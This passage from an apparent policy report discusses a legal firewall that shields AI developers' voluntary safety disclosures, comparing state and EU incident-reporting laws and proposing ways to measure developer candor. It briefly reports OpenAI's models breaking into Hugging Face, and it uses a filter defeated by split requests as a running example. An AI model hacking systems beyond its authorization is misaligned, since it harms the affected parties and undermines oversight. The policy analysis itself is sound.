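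Developers would have good reason to complain if former CAISI staff kept taking jobs in enforcement offices, and so would the public if CAISI kept asking for the same repair year after year.

### Publishing totals

Surgeons kept using staplers whose failures only the FDA could see, so CAISI should publish something about what it learns. California requires its emergency office to produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it reviews.

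Anonymity is hard to protect when there are only a few developers. If CAISI published that one company had reported a filter failure on two models in March, journalists might soon work out which company. CAISI could instead publish totals for each type of failure over several months, and wait to describe a weakness until everyone with a similar filter had had time to fix it. The totals need to be specific enough that a business using AI models could change something after reading them, but not so detailed that newspapers name the developer within a week.

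### Expiry and old files

An expiry date forces Congress to look at the results before it renews the firewall. But Congress can also let a law lapse by accident, as it has done twice with the 2015 cyber law, and a company will hesitate to share a finding that regulators might be free to use in three years. The simplest solution is to let the firewall expire only for new messages. Protecting old messages permanently restricts regulators little, provided the clause does not also protect the underlying facts.

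Developers may also want CAISI to delete old files, since deleted files can't leak. Deletion would destroy the records researchers need to judge whether the firewall worked. CAISI could instead keep the files sealed and, once no affected model is in use, delete only the dangerous details, such as the exact requests that defeat a filter. If disclosures decline in the months before the expiry date, developers probably don't trust the rule on old files.

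### A model clause

Put together, these choices might produce the following clause. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. If a developer voluntarily tells the evaluator about a safety problem, no federal, state or local official may use that disclosure, or evidence found because of it, to penalize the developer. This protection includes documents that the developer wrote only for the evaluator.
2. Officials may use the same facts if they learn them in another way, including from the developer's ordinary records.
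3. If the developer shows that an agency had access to the disclosure before it collected its evidence, the agency must show that the evidence came from an independent source. Otherwise the court must exclude it.
4. The developer must disclose the problem within 10 days of discovering it, and repair it or otherwise protect users within 60 days. If it misses either deadline, the evaluator must tell the Justice Department, which may ask a court to end the protection.
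5. The protection does not cover reports or audits that a law requires, deliberate crimes, or statements that the developer knew were false or misleading.
6. Officials may use a disclosure to write rules for the whole industry. They may also use it for up to 30 days to stop an imminent risk of death or serious injury, if the head of the agency explains the risk in writing.
7. The evaluator must record everyone who reads a disclosure. Each year it must publish the number of problems disclosed, repairs verified and emergency orders issued.
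8. This clause applies to disclosures made in the next five years. They stay protected after that.

This clause would do very little for the company that wrote to CAISI after its former employee complained. The attorney general's investigation began with the employee, and CAISI's log would show that nobody in the attorney general's office had read the disclosure. The attorney general could subpoena the test log, the emails and the sales memo and use them in court. She couldn't use the covering message at first, but a court could release it because the company had known about the failure for two months and had missed the 10-day deadline.

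Now suppose the company had written to CAISI the morning after it found the flaw, before anyone complained, and had repaired the filter in six weeks. The attorney general could not use the message or start an investigation because of it. If a customer complained a year later, she could investigate and subpoena the test log, just as she could have if the company had never written, so the company would be no worse off for reporting the flaw.

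A leak is the hardest case. Suppose a CAISI official mentions the filter to the attorney general's staff, who try split requests on the public model the next day. The court excludes these tests because the company can show that the attorney general's office had access to the shared information, and she has no other source. If an employee later comes forward without prompting from her office, she can start again from the employee's evidence.

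The clause won't persuade every developer to share safety data. It gives little reassurance to a developer that mainly fears its rivals. A developer that can't protect users within 60 days may also decide not to share. A drafter who wants developers to report unsolved problems could drop the 60-day deadline for models that are not yet in use, since they have no users to protect.

### Making developers report instead

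Congress could also require developers to report failures and let regulators use the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already take this approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as a third state with an incident-reporting law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to meet duties under the Act.

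| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services. Urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
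| Can the public obtain it? | No, it is exempt from the public-records law | No, it is exempt from the public-records law | Generally not, because officials must protect confidential information |
| Can regulators act on it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three restrict publicity, but none has a firewall. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal website, California's attorney general or emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The attorney general can also seek civil penalties for violations. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

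The broken filter would probably not trigger an incident report under any of them, because most of their reporting triggers require actual harm. Under the RAISE Act, for example, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, every three months by default, but only for risks from using models inside the company (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The EU code is broader. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model's serious risks and safeguards, and the failed filter would probably belong there.

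There is little evidence so far. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and California's first summary of incidents is not due until after January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. In the best-known test, SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out the law, says California still has to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents.

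Even for a reportable incident, a company could comply with a one-paragraph report. SB 53's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. CAISI would want the failed requests, the success rate and the engineers' theory of the cause, but a penalty for not filing does little to get companies to share those details.

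Verification is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California may now address this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that a state report in November recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and emergency power to order an immediate shutdown. Independent testing would make it riskier for developers to hide problems, but the shutdown power would also make it riskier to disclose them, because a developer's own report could take its model off the market.

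Mandatory reporting works best for events that a law can define and an outsider might discover, such as stolen model weights or an attack on another company. It works less well for early doubts and unexplained test results. Congress could require a brief report of every serious safeguard failure and use the model clause to protect the developer's explanation. The attorney general would then learn that the filter had failed, and CAISI would be more likely to learn why.

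A federal firewall could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 lets a developer meet California's reporting duty by following a federal standard that the emergency office has approved as equivalent. If a firewall covered the federal reports, California could lose evidence that it can use today. The model clause avoids this by excluding mandatory reports from the firewall.

### Audits, hybrid reporting and industry bodies

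An auditor with enough access can check for itself, so it depends less on the company's candor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

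Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" to encourage good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would depend on auditors following established best practices, and it should not create a gap in liability. Unlike a firewall, it protects the people who look for problems rather than the company that has one. A legislature could also reduce the penalty for a developer that fixes the problems its auditor finds, which would give the developer a reason to choose a thorough auditor.

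Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and create a body to oversee the auditors. California has begun to do some of this through two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Access is the harder problem, because a company can still redact what matters most, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

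*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor, favored a hybrid system in which developers must report certain incidents and others, such as users, may report them voluntarily. SB 53's portal accepts reports from both. Outsiders' reports make a hidden failure more likely to come out, which gives developers another reason to report it themselves.

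SB 53 requires the emergency office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's optional. That keeps the work manageable if the public sends many weak complaints, as critics might warn, but a good tip could go unread. Users also can't see failures that stay inside the company, so the system depends on employees to report those. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public-records requests.

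Companies could also tell each other about failures through an industry body. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to make AI more secure, with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though this recommendation benefits them less directly than their proposals on testing and auditing.

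An industry body could warn every developer about split requests within hours, and it can't fine anyone. But a company that keeps a problem from CAISI because it worries about rivals is unlikely to share it with a body those rivals belong to, and members may agree that a problem needs no public warning. The body could reduce the competitive risk by describing the attack without naming the company or explaining how its filter works. A duty to report serious weaknesses to CAISI would address the secrecy, but some members would then share less.

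Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help a small state that lacks its own experts. But each additional regulator that reads a voluntary disclosure gives the company another chance to argue that a regulator's evidence came from that disclosure. A state that wants to protect its own investigations from this argument may be better off not reading other states' voluntary disclosures.

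## Measuring whether developers have become more candid

Even if CAISI received twice as many reports in the year after a firewall took effect, that would prove little about whether developers had become more candid. A developer could send hundreds of reports about minor glitches and never mention a serious problem such as a failing filter. A single contributor can also multiply the total, as happened in cyber information sharing.

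A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Offshore oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico must report failures of the equipment that prevents blowouts. They reported 337 failures in 2023, the fewest since reporting began, even though drilling activity was at its peak, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023). The bureau took the lower failure rate as a sign of better performance, but companies may also have reported a smaller share of their failures. Bud's Offshore Energy points out that in 2020, fewer than half of the active operators and rigs with surface equipment reported.

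The bureau therefore also searches the regulator's records of well activity for failures that nobody reported. Those records may show that a crew had to pull up a blowout preventer for repair, even if the company didn't report the failure. AI developers leave similar traces when they patch a filter overnight or postpone a launch. CAISI could ask what prompted each change and check whether the developer had disclosed the problem.

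### Better measures than the number of reports

Apart from whether a developer shares anything at all, each part of candor needs its own measure.

| Part of candor | Measure | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Share of the serious findings known to the developer that it disclosed | The developer may grade a serious finding as minor |
| Speed | Share of known serious findings disclosed within 30 days | The developer may record the discovery late |
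| Severity | Share of disclosed findings that are severe, compared with the share in the developer's own records | A developer with few severe problems has few to disclose |
| Accuracy | Later corrections, and results that CAISI can't reproduce | Careful developers may correct themselves more often |
| Search effort | Staff time, computing power and kinds of attack tried on each model | A developer can spend a lot of time on easy tests |

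Average delay is a poor measure of speed because it leaves out findings that are still secret. Suppose a developer disclosed five findings within ten days and has kept five others secret for a year. Its average delay would be at most ten days, even though half its findings are still undisclosed. SafeOCS's *WCE*, a public dashboard for the offshore program, also leaves out unreported events, since it gives the percentage of *received* reports that arrived within 30 days. CAISI should also calculate speed separately for the worst findings, because drug companies were slowest to report deaths.

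A prompt report can still omit the facts that would make it useful. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* cites an American study that checked drug reports for four basic facts, such as the patient's age and the date of the reaction. All four appeared in 41.4% of manufacturers' reports, compared with 86.2% of reports directly from patients and health workers. For AI, CAISI could check whether each disclosure gives the model version, the requests used, and the number of tries and failures.

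Search effort is hard to compare across developers or years. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when researchers can compare the success rates of attacks on AI models. If a filter failed in 12 of 30 tries last year and 3 of 30 this year, the filter may have improved or the testers may have used weaker attacks. Repeating a fixed set of attacks every year would help show which happened.

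### Estimating how many problems the developer left out

Suppose a developer discloses 30 problems with a new model. CAISI searches independently and finds 20, of which the developer had disclosed 12, or 60%. If those 20 are typical, the developer's 30 are also about 60% of the total, so the total is about 30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

| | CAISI found it | CAISI missed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
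| Developer disclosed it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Developer did not disclose it | 8 | 12 (estimated) | 20 (estimated) |
| Total | 20 | 30 (estimated) | 50 (estimated) |

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count wild animals by catching them twice. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common correction for small numbers, which gives 49 problems instead of 50. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. The type of 95% interval these researchers prefer runs from about 42 to 76 problems, so the developer may have disclosed anywhere from 39% to 72% of them.

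The US Justice Department has used the method on voluntary reports of bad news, in this case killings by police, which local agencies could report to two federal programs. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) compared the two programs' lists and estimated that there had been at least 7,427 killings over eight years. The Arrest-Related Deaths Program had recorded 49% of these, and 28% appeared on neither list. The program's coverage improved once officials began searching the web for cases themselves, and reached 69% in 2011.

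### How the overlap estimate can fail

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If CAISI's testers read the developer's list first, they will probably confirm more of the problems on it. An overlap of 16 would reduce the estimated total to 37.5 and make the developer look 80% candid. If the testers avoided problems that the developer had disclosed, the overlap would shrink and the developer would look secretive. The developer should therefore submit its list before CAISI starts, and the testers should not see it until they finish.

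The method also assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice, both sides find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, which makes the total look too small. Suppose the 50 problems in the example are a mixture:

| | Developer | CAISI | Both | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious problems | 18 | 12 | 10 | about 22 |
| Subtle problems | 12 | 8 | 2 | 48 |

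The lists are the same length as before, but the total is now about 70 and the developer has disclosed only 43%. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) explains that splitting problems into categories this way reduces the error. The split also leaves fewer problems in each category to estimate from.

Different search methods can instead make the estimate too high. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI models with a conventional security scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the scanner's examples of some types of flaw, but only 8% of those involving missing resource limits and none of several other types. If a developer's and CAISI's methods differed this much, their lists would overlap little, and the estimate would include many hidden problems that didn't exist.

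CAISI also has to recognize when two entries describe the same problem. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this with incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, where the true number of actions was known. With exact matching, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Matching the logs by what each action did lowered that rate to 89% in one setting and 40% in another, and nothing in the results showed that the intervals had become less reliable. CAISI and the developer would need to agree in advance on how to count problems, for example whether one filter that fails on two models counts as one problem or two.

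Since these errors are hard to detect afterward, CAISI should publish a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops intervals that allow for some dependence between lists. In the example, if disclosed problems had twice the odds of being found by CAISI as undisclosed ones, 24 problems would be missing from both lists instead of 12, and the share of problems the developer disclosed would fall from 60% to 48%.

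### Choosing the tests at random

CAISI can avoid much of the problem by choosing what to test at random. Doerfler and colleagues show that if the second search is a random sample, the estimate works even when the first list is unrepresentative. The sample should be drawn after voluntary reporting closes, so that it can't influence what people report, according to *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022).

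For AI, CAISI could write a catalog of 1,000 test scenarios. Suppose a developer discloses that its model fails 30 of them. CAISI then runs 400 chosen at random and finds 20 failures, including 8 that the developer did not disclose. Since CAISI ran 40% of the scenarios, it can estimate that the whole catalog contains about 8 / 0.4 = 20 undisclosed failures. With the 30 disclosed failures, that again makes about 50 in total.

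This works only for problems in the catalog. If nobody at CAISI had thought of splitting a harmful request into harmless steps, the random sample would miss the broken filter too.

### Did the developer know?

The developer may have withheld the 8 problems that only CAISI reported, or it may have missed them. Its test logs, bug reports and internal messages can help show which ones it knew about. If they show that it knew about 5 of the 8, then it knew about 17 of the 20 problems CAISI found (85%) and disclosed 12 of those 17 (71%).

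The two percentages multiply to the original 60%, but they reflect different failings. A firewall that makes the developer less afraid to share should raise the 71%, and if it also makes the developer less afraid to test, it should raise the 85% too. A reader who looks only at the 60% could miss an improvement in one of them.

Researchers need to define when a developer "knew" about a failure, because automated tests can produce thousands of failures that no employee ever reads. One reasonable rule is that the developer knows about a failure once a person or a reviewing AI system has flagged it. The researchers should also interview engineers, since a company worried about its records may discuss bad results only in conversation.

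A Norwegian experiment shows why the records matter. From 2007, the environmental agency randomly chose which importers would fill in a compliance form themselves and which would be visited by an official who filled in the same form. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports that the agency found violations in 30% of the self-audits and 54% of the visits. Because the choice was random, the visited companies are unlikely to have been worse at complying. But Telle could not determine whether companies were hiding violations or didn't understand the rules, and the agency had not recorded how serious the violations were.

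CAISI could run a similar experiment by randomly splitting a set of topics in half. The developer would test itself on one half, and CAISI would run the same tests on the other. CAISI could then use the developer's records to answer the question that Telle could not.

### Separating the firewall's effect from everything else

Even a real increase in candor after the law takes effect could have another cause, such as a scandal or a new state law. Four comparisons could help isolate the firewall's effect.

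To compare candor before and after the law, researchers need at least a year of measurements from before it. They can reconstruct some of these measurements from old test logs by checking which findings reached CAISI and when. The baseline should begin well before the last months leading up to the protection, because developers may hold back findings in those months, which would make the firewall look more effective than it is.

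Researchers could compare voluntary reports to CAISI, which the firewall protects, with the unprotected incident reports and audits that the June draft makes mandatory. If the voluntary reports became faster and more complete while the others stayed the same, the firewall would be a likely cause. However, a developer might just move bad news into the protected channel, so researchers should follow each finding across all channels instead of counting the reports in each.

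Congress could stagger the start dates, protecting findings about cyberattacks first and findings about biological weapons six months later. If disclosure rose in each area only when its protection began, a scandal or a general trend would be a less likely explanation for the increase.

If a firewall makes developers more candid, disclosure should fall when it expires, unless developers expect Congress to renew it. Researchers would need monthly data to see the drop if the lapse were as short as the 2015 cyber law's. The June draft's override of state AI laws would also last three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If the override and the firewall ended together, researchers could not easily tell which expiration had changed developers' behavior.

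### What four developers can show

The June draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Even if all four became more candid after the firewall started, the result would not meet the usual statistical standard. If each developer were equally likely to become more or less candid by chance, all four would become more candid one time in 16, and researchers usually require odds of one in 20 or less.

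Looking at individual findings helps, but less than their number suggests, because the same lawyers probably decide many of the cases at each company. Suppose researchers check 25 serious findings per developer before the law and 25 after it, and developers disclosed 60% of them before. If every disclosure decision were independent, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 78%. With even a modest correlation of 0.1 between a company's decisions, its 25 findings provide about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the disclosure rate would have to rise to about 90% for the study to have the same chance of detecting the change.

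A firewall that raised disclosure from 60% to 70% could be well worth having, but this study would probably not detect an increase of that size. Congress should therefore not treat a failure to find an effect as proof that the firewall had none.

Randomizing when protection starts would make a small study more informative. If each developer got early protection for two of four topics, chosen at random, there would be 1,296 possible arrangements. A consistent rise in candor on the protected topics would then be hard to dismiss as luck, and no developer would get more protection than its rivals. The main weakness is that developers who become more open about one topic may also become more open about the others, which would make the firewall's effect look smaller.

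### Measuring the shield effect

To measure what regulators lose, each enforcement office should record every case in which a company invokes the firewall. It should note whether it dropped the case, narrowed it, settled for less or went ahead with other evidence, and how long the dispute delayed the case. Lawyers from outside the office should review the dropped cases, because officials may blame the firewall when they drop a case that was weak anyway.

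This count gives only a minimum, because it leaves out cases that were never opened. A state attorney general may not know about the broken filter, and an official who expects a long argument over evidence may decide not to open a case. Independent reviewers could set a maximum by counting the protected disclosures that describe a likely violation on which no regulator acted. Many of those violations would have stayed unknown without the firewall, so the true loss lies between the two counts.

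Suppose developers disclose 40 likely violations in a year. Regulators penalize 10 of them using independent evidence, drop 3 cases because of the firewall and never open a case on the other 27. The shield effect is then between 3 and 30 lost cases, depending on how many of those 27 regulators would have pursued without the firewall. Staggering the firewall's start dates by topic could narrow that range by showing whether regulators bring fewer cases on protected topics than on topics not yet protected.

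### Who could collect the data

The researchers would need to see protected disclosures, company records and enforcement files together, which a firewall is supposed to prevent regulators from doing. CAISI is also a poor choice because it would be judging its own program. The outside auditors in the June draft can examine company records, but regulators may use what the auditors report.

A government statistical agency would be better placed to measure candor. The offshore regulator sponsors SafeOCS, the offshore reporting program, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it independently under a confidentiality law for statistical data. The regulator gives the bureau data on wells to check companies' reports against, and the bureau publishes the combined results. When the bureau set up a channel for reporting near misses, it promised to protect the identities of the people and organizations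 in those reports from the regulator as well as the public.

An AI version could work the same way. CAISI, the developers and the enforcement offices would send their records to the statistical agency, which would match them and publish only totals. Those totals should cover all the developers over a year or more, because with only four companies, a rival might otherwise work out which company had the failures.

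Confidentiality alone may not get developers to cooperate. The near-miss program opened to employees and companies in 2015, but according to later slides from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, only companies were reporting, and only events that regulations required them to report. Congress could instead limit the firewall's protection to developers that let the statistical agency check a random sample of their test logs.
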